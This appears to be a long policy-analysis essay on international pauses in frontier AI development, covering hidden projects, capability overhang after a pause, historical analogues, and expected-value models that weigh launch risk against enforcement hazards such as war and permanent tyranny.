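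Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite opinion polls, open letters, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But that order has since been revoked, and public concern does not show that leaders fear catastrophe more than they want to win. The game also leaves out detection, punishment and third countries, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a halt harder to sustain. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

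### Whether a hidden project could catch up

Supporters of an agreement reply that a secret project would be smaller and slower than an open one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

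How long a hidden project would take to build a dangerous system depends on how strongly progress depends on compute. Suppose an open race using all the world's chips was one year from such a system when the halt began, and a hidden project has a fraction *f* of those chips. If the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*, the project needs 1 / *f*^*a* years. The 5 per cent column corresponds to about a million chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

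| Speed of progress varies with | Time with 1.5% of chips | Time with 5% of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (*a* = 1) | 67 years | 20 years |
| Square root of compute (*a* = 0.5) | 8 years | 4.5 years |
| Fourth root of compute (*a* = 0.25) | 3 years | 2 years |

These are illustrations, but they show that the reply is strong only if research needs a lot of computing power. Participants in the *AI 2040* discussion disagree about whether it does. One claims that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, while another expects someone to discover a method that works on modest hardware.

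Openness could also help a hidden project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants companies to share "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. A secret team could then use the companies' discoveries without repeating the experiments. The AI Futures Project would limit this by holding back new algorithms and relying more on additional chips for progress, but those chips would add to the "dry tinder" that Davidson worries about.

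The reply is therefore most convincing for a halt that lasts a few years and in which inspectors have traced nearly all the chips. It becomes less convincing as hardware and algorithms improve, and it does not apply to an exempt military project, which could openly use a large share of a country's computing power.

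## Sudden capability gains when a pause ends

When a pause ends, developers may have more and better chips, and better algorithms, than when they stopped. The unused potential for more capable AI that builds up during a pause is called overhang, and developers can use it quickly afterwards. A large overhang could compress several years of progress into months. People who think steady progress is safer often give this as a reason not to pause at all.

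### What can build up

Chips get better during a pause if chipmakers still have customers. A ban on large training runs does not stop gamers, scientists or companies running existing AI models from buying new hardware.

Chips can also pile up during a pause. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would stop most software progress around 2030 but keep adding computing power. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, describes total compute growing about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The Berkeley professors' proposed halt to making training chips would avoid most of this buildup. Two of them suggest in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, that the halt might last ten years.

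Researchers may meanwhile find better algorithms on paper or in small experiments, and companies may save the money they would have spent on training.

The type of limit affects how much of this potential remains unused. Under a fixed cap on compute, developers can use better algorithms in permitted training runs immediately, so AI continues to improve during the pause and less unused potential remains when it ends. A ban on more capable models would hold those gains back until the ban ended.

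### Two models of catching up

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, compares two simplified models of what happens next. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year pause leaves AI five years behind where it would have been. In the other, developers jump straight to where they would have been without the pause. If capability normally grows by *r* a year, its level just after a pause of *T* years is

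*C* = *C*₀ + κ*rT*,

where *C*₀ is the level before the pause and κ is the share of the lost progress that developers recover at once. The two models set κ at 0 and 1. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies in between but does not know where.

One way to think about κ is to imagine a company in 2018 with the computing power that later trained GPT-4. It would probably have built a weaker model, because developers learn from each large run how to do the next one. Progress also brings in revenue, investment, skilled staff and user data, and AI tools speed up research. A pause would interrupt all of these, so developers would be unlikely to catch up completely afterwards.

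A high κ makes overhang dangerous, but it also means that a leading company could recover quickly from a short voluntary pause. The company would therefore give up little of its lead by pausing alone.

Recent pauses provide little evidence. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research while it delays pre-training its next model. Amodei expects this work to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). That would put κ between 0 and 1, though it is a forecast by the company's own chief executive. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). That was probably too short for any rebound to be visible.

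### A five-year pause

Suppose that a pause lasts five years, that hardware price-performance doubles every two and a half years, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At the end, the same money would buy

2^(5 / 2.5) = 4 times the physical compute,

and each operation would achieve as much as 3^5 = 243 operations did before. Effective compute would therefore be 4 × 243, or about 970 times its old level, without any increase in spending.

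ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. If every tenfold increase in compute adds a step of similar size, a 970-fold increase would make the resulting AI about three steps more capable, not 970 times as capable.

The jump is also smaller than the gain developers would have made without a pause, because their budgets would have grown. The economist Li Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That is a fourfold increase each year, or twelvefold with the threefold gain from algorithms. At that rate, developers would normally reach 970x in about 2.8 years, so the jump would recover 55 per cent of the five lost years. If developers could also spend ten times as much on the first run after the pause, they would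 recover about 74 per cent.

Better hardware contributes very little to these results, since a fourfold gain equals about seven months of normal progress. A very large jump would also require algorithms to keep improving, or chips and money to accumulate.

### Whether algorithms advance without new compute

Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, so a pause that restricts experiments should slow their work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research:

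d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

Here *A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *E* is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once growth has settled down, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If that growth rate halved, yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would fall from 3x to about 1.7x, and the gain over five years would fall from 243-fold to about 16-fold.

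Regulators might instead hold experimental compute at its level before the pause. The model then implies that efficiency after *t* years is

*A*(*t*) / *A*(0) = (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β),

where *g* is the initial growth rate, about 1.1 for algorithms that were improving threefold a year. With β set at 1 for illustration, the gain after five years is only 6.5-fold. If all experiments stopped, the model would allow no progress in algorithms at all.

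Progress would also slow if many efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but only a 155-fold gain for runs held at 10^18 FLOP, both taken from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Almost all of the smaller gain came from the switch to the transformer.

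The next table applies these possibilities to the five-year pause. The last column assumes twelvefold annual growth in effective compute before the pause.

| Progress in algorithms during the pause | Gain from algorithms | Gain including hardware | Share of lost progress recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 3x a year | 243x | 970x | 55% |
| Doubles every 13 months | 25x | 98x | 37% |
| Experimental compute grows at half its old rate | 16x | 62x | 33% |
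| Experimental compute stays fixed, with β = 1 | 6.5x | 26x | 26% |
| Stops completely | 1x | 4x | 11% |

The low figures depend on experiments being the bottleneck, and the evidence for that is limited. Whitfill and his colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that training compute predicted fairly well the length of software tasks each model could complete with a 50% success rate. This supports a link between training compute and capability, but does not test whether better algorithms come mainly from experiments.

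A shortage of researchers, rather than of compute, could be what limits AI progress, and AI might increasingly do researchers' work. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast with the help of AI. If researchers could keep using today's AI during a pause, they might find many improvements with little extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone.

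Developers can also discover many useful techniques with only small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of a set of known techniques developers could still have discovered under various compute caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This can be reconciled with Forethought's argument, because a technique can be easy to discover in a small experiment and still deliver most of its benefit in a large run. Forethought's example is an algorithm that saves a factor of three today but might save a factor of 100 if it were first used later, with far more compute. Some of the progress missing from the table could therefore appear after the pause, when training runs grow again. The figures for slower progress are more reliable as estimates of the first jump than of the whole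 rebound.

### Why speed might be dangerous

Developers usually learn about a model's faults by testing it and watching people use it, and they correct some before building the next model. If several generations arrived within a few months, developers would have less time to notice a failure and might repeat it in a more powerful system. Governments, courts and employers would also have less time to adapt. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous, because researchers will then have better models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. A pause that added time early on but hurried developers through that later period could do more harm than good.

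The most extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would speed up such an explosion about fivefold. With the build-up of compute in Plan A, an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

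The estimate for 2040 depends on the rule holding across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but experiments take time however many chips are available. Gan uses a weaker relationship, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. The year of research would then shrink to about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040. Either would leave governments very little time to respond.

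Faster progress would also make small differences between rivals matter more. At 25 times the old speed, a country that restarted two weeks before its rival would gain a lead that used to take almost a year to build. Each side would therefore have a strong reason to restart first.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, however, Gan finds that faster progress after a pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe. He separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which adds up each month, from the danger of advancing to a new one. In his example, compute doubles every six months, so a company that has paused moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 per cent, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. A pause that starts after month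 12.8 raises the risk, because the company spends the year with a more dangerous model.

This depends on how the danger of advancing varies with speed. Suppose that developers advance at speed *v* and that the monthly danger is *kv*^*p*. They need 1/*v* months to cover a given stretch of capability, so the total danger over that stretch is

*kv*^*p* × 1/*v* = *kv*^(*p* − 1).

Gan assumes that *p* is 1, which would mean that speed makes no difference to this part of the risk. If *p* is 2, going twice as fast doubles that risk. The worry about overhang is essentially that *p* is greater than 1, as it would be if haste led people to skip tests or miss warnings. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could then add risk. Nobody has measured *p* for AI, and his 75 per cent is a scenario figure taken from the AI Futures Project.

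### Pauses in other technologies

If overhang were common, other technologies should have advanced suddenly after interruptions. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then a rapid return to the trend, but found no good example.

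The closest example of a sudden gain after a pause was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years. Progress then stopped again before the record had quite reached the old trend. Only a few people were trying to break the record, so someone might have used a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

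The graph of progress in optical cables looks much more like overhang, but progress paused because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cables would work. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Neither case shows what happens when a government interrupts a technology and then lets it resume.

Prohibition is an example of a ban that ended. The United States outlawed alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general kept improving. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which gives no sign that the cost fell suddenly.

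He also considers nuclear power, where construction costs were falling in the 1960s until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. If technologies always caught up with their old trend, repealing those rules would make nuclear plants about a million times cheaper. Even supporters of nuclear power hope for only a tenfold reduction.

A reader suggested that Heninger had missed the naval treaties between the world wars. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited warships while aircraft kept improving. After the limits ended in 1936 and war came, the United States rapidly built aircraft carriers. One reader calculated that the US Navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

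Heninger checked the figures and at first saw something like overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for other great powers. He stopped relying on the data after learning that they mixed warships with support vessels and that some figures were wrong by a factor of ten. A naval history writer he consulted argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty. The case is weak evidence that the treaty created an overhang, but it does show how quickly a government can expand production once limits end and war begins. In AI, a similar surge of spending would add to any overhang that had already built up.

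Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang seems rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. Investors lose interest in a banned technology, and skilled people change careers. A pause can also slow the supply of whatever the technology needs. AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve them if training stopped, whereas racing cars had no effect on the market for jet engines.

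These are good reasons to doubt a complete catch-up, but AI differs from Heninger's cases because a developer with more chips can usually get a better model by training a larger one with familiar methods. Engineers had to redesign cars around the jet engine. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the unused potential available when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Factories already made nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, and an enormous amount of text was already digital. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of that year. No pause had created this potential, and developers took years to use it, but the episode suggests that AI developers can put spare resources to use unusually fast.

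### Whether the limits would end suddenly

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would probably do more harm than good, partly because of overhang. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarizes a debate that included Belrose, quotes the argument that countries outside the pause would start to catch up, political pressure to end it would grow, and governments would find it hard to lift the limits gradually. The post also reports Matthew Barnett's view that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or require increasingly harsh international pressure.

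Stein-Perlman responds to such arguments by saying that overhang matters only if developers can catch up and if the limits end suddenly or someone evades them. The limits could end suddenly if a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a frightening advance abroad. He considers this plausible but far from inevitable. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or restricting the spread of ideas, need not create an overhang.

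Belrose's political argument is strong, since a government that sees a rival catching up is unlikely to follow a careful timetable. The technical argument is weaker for a pause that also restricts chips and research, because the jump in capabilities when it ends might then equal only months of normal progress.

If governments lifted the limits in stages, they could stop when a new model revealed a problem, but the stages might have to last a long time. Suppose that after the five-year pause, regulators let effective compute grow twelvefold a year, the pre-pause rate, and budgets stay the same. Better hardware and algorithms would still multiply the effective compute available to developers almost fourfold each year, so the 970x overhang would take about six years to disappear. Throughout that time, companies would know they could go faster, and each election or international crisis would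 give them another chance to get the remaining limits removed.

The overhang that builds up during a pause can also help cause the pause to collapse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and one six months behind. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stayed paused. If it broke the agreement after two years in which both sides complied but kept adding chips, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less time to discover the violation and respond, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring.

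With Gan's illustrative values, the necessary monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause he considers for Plan A. But he assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout. If the parties also limited the supply of new chips, the agreement would remain worth the cost of monitoring for much longer.

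A pause would probably collapse during a crisis, when each government suspected the other of having already restarted. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* expects a complete pause to collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps leaving relations between the great powers worse than before. Governments would then want to use every available chip at once and might cut short the tests that the pause had given researchers time to develop. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* takes the danger of accumulated compute seriously but judges that a simple slowdown is probably, though not reliably, better than none. That is most plausible if researchers learn a lot about safety during the pause, because that knowledge would still be useful after a chaotic restart.

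## Entering enforcement hazards in expected-value models

A slowdown reduces launch risk but adds dangers that accumulate while people wait. To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, a planner can estimate the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe with and without it. This chance is an expected value in which every good outcome counts as 1 and every catastrophe as 0. Bostrom describes a minimal model of this kind, which Binder published in 2021. The model weighs launch risk against background hazard and omits enforcement hazards, but they are easy to add.

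Nobody has measured the inputs, so the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative. They help identify which assumptions matter most, but they are not estimates of how dangerous a real slowdown would be.

### Binder's model

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would end in catastrophe with probability *p*₀, and that safety research reduces this launch risk at a continuous rate *r*. After *T* years the launch risk is *p*₀ exp(−*rT*), where exp is the exponential function. During the wait, some other existential catastrophe could occur, with a yearly hazard *h*. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is therefore

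*S*(*T*) = exp(−*hT*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rT*)].

The model assumes that a successful launch ends all danger, because a well-behaved superintelligence would protect people from everything else.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the proportional loss from another year of exposure. If *p* is the launch risk that remains after *T* years, the gain and the loss are equal when

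*rp* / (1 − *p*) = *h*, or equivalently *p* = *h* / (*r* + *h*).

Setting *p* equal to *p*₀ exp(−*rT*) and solving for *T* gives

best delay = (1 / *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*r* + *h*) / *h*].

This is positive only if

*h* < *rp*₀ / (1 − *p*₀).

If the hazard is any higher, launching immediately is safer than any delay. Bostrom's own model concerns the life expectancy of people alive today, and its delay formula reduces to the same expression if nobody dies after a successful launch.

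The launch risk that people should accept, *h* / (*r* + *h*), does not depend on the initial risk, *p*₀, though a higher *p*₀ means a longer wait to reach that level. If *h* is higher, people should stop waiting sooner and accept more launch risk.

### Adding the hazards of enforcement

To include enforcement, we can split *h* into the background hazard *b* and a yearly enforcement hazard *e*. A further term, *c*, is the chance that imposing the limits causes a catastrophe at the outset, for instance through a war over chips. The chance of survival becomes

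*S*(*T*) = (1 − *c*) × exp[−(*b* + *e*)*T*] × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rT*)].

The one-off risk *c* is the same regardless of the pause's length, so it affects whether to start a pause but not how long it should last. Both *c* and *e* include only existential outcomes, such as extinction or permanent tyranny, so they exclude a war that humanity recovers from.

Suppose *p*₀ is 20 per cent, *r* is 0.1 (so launch risk falls by about a tenth each year), and *b* is 0.1 per cent a year. An immediate launch then has an 80 per cent chance of going well. The next table gives the best delay for different values of *e*. Its last column shows the value of *c* that would cancel the benefit of pausing.

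| Enforcement hazard per year | Best delay | Launch risk at the end | Chance of survival if *c* = 0 | One-off risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 2.0% | 93.6% | 14.5% |
| 0.4% | 14 years | 4.8% | 88.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.9% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84.0% | 4.8% |
| 1.9% | 2 years | 16.7% | 80.3% | 0.4% |
| 2.4% or more | None | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0 |

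An enforcement hazard of 0.4 per cent a year shortens the best delay by more than half. The shorter delay still raises the chance of survival by almost nine percentage points, but a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe when governments impose it would cancel that gain. No delay is worthwhile once the total hazard, including the background hazard, reaches 2.5 per cent a year.

Most of the benefit of a pause comes early. With *e* at 0.4 per cent, a five-year pause gives an 85.7 per cent chance of survival, achieving about two-thirds of the gain from the best pause. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough. In this example, a five-year pause would cut launch risk from 20 to 12 per cent. A planner who ignored the risk from enforcement and paused for 30 years would have an 85.2 per cent chance of survival, slightly lower than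 with a five-year pause.

One way to model overhang is to assume that it makes each year of waiting half as useful, which lowers *r* to 0.05. With *e* still at 0.4 per cent, the chance of survival drops from 88.6 to 84.0 per cent. The best delay lengthens from 14 to 16 years because more launch risk remains to be removed. The cut-off for the total hazard also halves, to 1.25 per cent a year.

The abrupt end of a pause might instead double the remaining launch risk. The best delay would then be 21 years, with an 85.6 per cent chance of survival, and any pause shorter than about nine years would be worse than none. A large jump in risk at the end therefore weakens the case for short pauses most, although a short pause also gives overhang less time to build up. A planner should use one of these treatments or divide the effect between them, because applying both in full would count the same overhang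 twice.

### Launch risk and the speed of safety research

Disagreements about AI itself can easily outweigh disagreements about enforcement. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists several estimates of catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project's example uses 75 per cent, Samotsvety Forecasting gave 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates concern different events and periods, so none directly measures *p*₀. The next table still uses them as values of *p*₀, with *r* at 0.1 and a total hazard of 0.5 per cent a year.

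| Launch risk now | Best delay | Survival without a pause | Survival with the best pause | One-off risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 months | 95.0% | 95.0% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 7 years | 90.0% | 91.8% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 17 years | 75.0% | 87.7% | 14.4% |
| 75% | 28 years | 25.0% | 83.0% | 69.9% |

The tolerable one-off risk ranges from almost nothing to 70 per cent, so disputes such as the one over air strikes depend heavily on estimates of launch risk.

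The speed of safety research matters about as much. Gan fits his model to the AI Futures Project's judgements and finds that a month of safety research at the usual level would remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. That means an *r* of about 1, ten times the value in the first table. With *p*₀ back at 20 per cent, the best delay would be less than four years and the chance of survival almost 98 per cent. If *r* were only 0.01, the cut-off would be 0.25 per cent a year, and a total hazard of 0.5 per cent would rule out any pause. Gan says nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

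He also extends Binder's condition to a period in which AI is already in use and improving. The value of pausing for another month is

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month's research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. His scenario follows the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. At the start, *mA* is 0.119 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Enforcement would have to add a hazard of almost 12 per cent a month to cancel that. By month 15.9 the value has fallen to zero even without any enforcement hazard, partly because there is less hazard left to prevent.

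The result depends on the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent figure. Gan's model also assumes that the developer obeys the rules, so it leaves out the coercion that might be needed to enforce them.

### From a crisis to an existential catastrophe

A planner could estimate the contribution of war to *e* by multiplying the chances of a series of events:

*e*(war) = yearly chance of a crisis × chance that it becomes a war × chance that someone uses nuclear weapons × chance that the result is existential.

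Rendall and colleagues discuss how AI rivalry could cause a crisis and a nuclear war, but they give no probabilities, and no estimate of the whole chain appears to exist. Suppose that a slowdown adds a 10 per cent yearly chance of a serious crisis, and that the later steps have probabilities of 5, 20 and 5 per cent. The product is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or 0.005 per cent a year. Adding this to the first example shortens the best delay by only about six months, from 30 years. To reach the 0.4 per cent a year that shortens it to 14 years, every figure in the chain would have to be about three times as high.

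The average can be much larger than the central estimate, though. A planner who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that all four figures should be tripled ought to use

0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 0.405% = 0.045% a year,

which is nine times the central figure. The low product is therefore reassuring only if the planner is fairly confident about each step.

Lock-in may contribute more to *e* than war does. The earlier illustration of surveillance leading to permanent rule gave a probability of 0.27 per cent. Spread evenly over a 14-year pause, that is about 0.02 per cent a year, nearly four times the war figure. Doubling every probability in both chains raises lock-in's contribution to about 0.6 per cent a year and war's to 0.08 per cent.

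A permanent tyranny is existential by definition, whereas most nuclear wars might leave enough survivors to rebuild. But locking in a tyranny takes time. A two-year pause that ends on schedule leaves little opportunity for it, while a war could start in the first month. Lock-in therefore matters more in long pauses, and war may be the larger hazard in short ones.

War also gets a low weight because the model counts only existential outcomes. In the original chain, the chance of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year, or 1.4 per cent over 14 years. The model leaves out the 95 per cent of those wars that are not existential, even though one of them could kill hundreds of millions of people. A government would want to see that risk separately. Such a war might also destroy the institutions doing safety research, which would reduce *r* for the survivors.

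### The risks of a race

Launching superintelligence immediately is seldom a realistic alternative to a slowdown, because countries would still need time to build it and might spend that time racing. An analyst who includes the risk of war during a slowdown but assumes peace without one makes the slowdown look worse than it is.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes a country to defeat by its rival, to war, and to loss of control over AI. These dangers belong in different parts of an expected-value model.

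Each year of the race carries a risk of war. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments might let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, especially in a weaker state that was falling behind. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides could overestimate their chances of winning. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

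Loss of control mainly affects launch risk. A race takes time and money away from safety research, discourages rivals from cooperating on it, and rewards developers who loosen restraints. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries to develop artificial general intelligence, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one project can cause a catastrophe, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

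Defeat by a rival is an existential catastrophe only if the winner's rule becomes permanent and terrible. But a planner who counts permanent tyranny as a danger of enforcement must also count it as a danger of a race. Otherwise, the planner would count a race that ends in dictatorship as a success because it produced superintelligence, while counting a dictatorship that uses a chip registry as a catastrophe.

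Suppose the alternative to a slowdown is a two-year race with no progress on safety and an extra hazard of 0.5 per cent a year from war. The chance of survival would fall from 80 to 79 per cent, and the 14-year pause in the first table could carry a one-off risk of 10.8 per cent before it lost its advantage, up from 9.8 per cent. If the race also raised launch risk from 20 to 25 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to 74 per cent, and the pause could carry a one-off risk of 16.4 per cent. A short race leaves little time for war, so its effect on launch risk may matter more than the added hazard from war.

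The difference is far larger in Gan's example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if two countries race at full speed and 27 per cent if both pause for a year and continue safety research. Enforcement would need about a 73 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe to cancel that gain. But the 80 and 27 per cent figures also rest on the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the danger, and neither includes the risk of war.

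Some people argue that a race could reduce launch risk. Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner says that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. They reply that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then persuade or force China to accept American terms. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety.

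They also doubt that a full race is already under way. China does not clearly talk or behave as though it is racing to superintelligence, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. A planner should therefore compare a slowdown with both a moderate rivalry and an all-out race. Treating an all-out race as certain would make almost any slowdown look good, including a badly designed one that helped provoke the race.

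### Counting one war twice

Many estimates of background hazard already include a war between the United States and China. If an analyst then estimates the total risk of such a war during a slowdown and adds it as an enforcement hazard, the same war appears under both *b* and *e*.

Suppose that the background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year includes 0.04 per cent from a catastrophic war over Taiwan, and that a slowdown would raise the risk of that war to 0.06 per cent. The enforcement hazard is the difference, 0.02 per cent, which gives a total hazard of 0.12 per cent. Adding the full 0.06 per cent would count the original 0.04 per cent twice and give a total of 0.16 per cent. In the example with *p*₀ at 20 per cent and *r* at 0.1, this mistake shortens the calculated best delay from 28 to 25 years.

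The slowdown could also reduce the risk of war by easing an AI race. If it cut the risk of war over Taiwan to 0.02 per cent, the total hazard would fall to 0.08 per cent and the best delay would be about 32 years. The analyst should start with the background hazard that would exist during the slowdown and add only the hazard that enforcement causes.

An estimate of *e* can also count the same war several times. A dispute over chips might make two governments suspicious, a false alarm might then convince one that the other was cheating, and an air strike might follow and lead to nuclear war. Adding separate estimates of the risk of nuclear war from chip disputes, false alarms and air strikes may count that war three times. It is safer to list complete sequences of events and assign each to a single outcome. Likewise, a war in the first month of a pause should not count towards both *c* and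 the first year's *e*.

### Hazards that change during a pause

A constant *e* simplifies the algebra, but the dangers of a slowdown will probably change over time. A crisis over chips may be most likely at the start. Surveillance may become more intrusive as algorithms improve, and suspicion may grow as the pause nears its end.

When *e* changes, the best time to stop depends on the hazard at that moment:

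*b* + *e*(*T*) = *rp* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose that *e* starts at 0.1 per cent a year and doubles every three years. The best pause is then about nine years, with an 88 per cent chance of survival. A planner who assumed that *e* would stay at 0.1 per cent would choose a 23-year pause, and keeping to that plan would reduce the chance of survival to 38 per cent. By the end of the 23 years, enforcement would be adding a hazard of over 20 per cent a year. Governments would presumably have noticed the increase by then, but might have noticed too late to dismantle the system safely.

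In Gan's model of agreements, the danger can grow during a pause because added computing power lets a cheating follower catch up faster as time goes on. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year, so an inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Even if the likelihood of cheating did not change, an attempt would be more likely to succeed, and each government would have to react faster to suspicious evidence.

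The background hazard, *b*, could also be very different for pauses of the same length that begin at different times. Bostrom thinks that AI just short of human-level generality could make the world more dangerous by spreading biological weapons, destabilising politics or provoking a major war. A pause at that level would prolong exposure to those dangers, while an earlier pause might avoid some of them.

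A planner should update the calculation as the pause goes on. The initial risk *c* drops out once the danger of imposing the limits has passed. A government might therefore be wise to continue a pause it has inherited, even if it would have been unwise to begin one. It could also be wise to end a pause that was a good idea when it began, if enforcement had become more dangerous than expected.

### Pauses that fail or overrun

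In Binder's model, people decide when to launch and nobody launches earlier. In a real slowdown, a secret project might do so, or an agreement might collapse. If the pause works with probability *q*, the chance of survival is

(1 − *c*) × [*q* × *S*(works) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(fails)].

The 14-year pause gives an 88.6 per cent chance of survival if it works. Suppose that when it fails, a secret project launches superintelligence after seven years, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of survival is then 67.6 per cent, counting the hazards of the wait. The pause beats an immediate launch only if its chance of working exceeds 59 per cent. If imposing the pause also carries a one-off risk of 5 per cent, the required chance rises to 79 per cent.

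Good monitoring does not justify setting *q* to 1. In Gan's example, an agreement can deter a rational government from cheating even if inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, because the reward for cheating is not worth the risk. But a government that cheated anyway, because it miscalculated or cared less about the consequences, would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

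A pause can also last as planned and still fail to make AI safer. If safety researchers learn nothing, *r* is zero, and waiting only adds exposure to other dangers. This could happen if a ban stopped them from studying the models they needed, or if their funding disappeared along with the companies' revenue.

Even a safe launch at the end might not prevent a catastrophe. Gan calculates that a two-year mutual pause leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe if the first country to reach the end of his scenario makes the world safe for everyone. If the other country's AI project continues and remains dangerous, the chance is 79 per cent. Binder's model assumes the first outcome, which is plausible if a superintelligence can stop dangerous projects elsewhere, but its owners would then also have enormous power over other countries.

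The formula also assumes that people end the pause on the best date. Bostrom compares the temptation to postpone a launch to a swimmer's temptation to put off getting into cold water. On each planned date, waiting a little longer may seem sensible, and a single international body with broad discretion could keep postponing the launch indefinitely. With *e* at 0.4 per cent a year, extending the pause from 14 to 30 years lowers the chance of survival from 88.6 to 85.2 per cent. If the pause lasts more than about 44 years, the chance falls below 80 per cent, and launching at the start would have been better.

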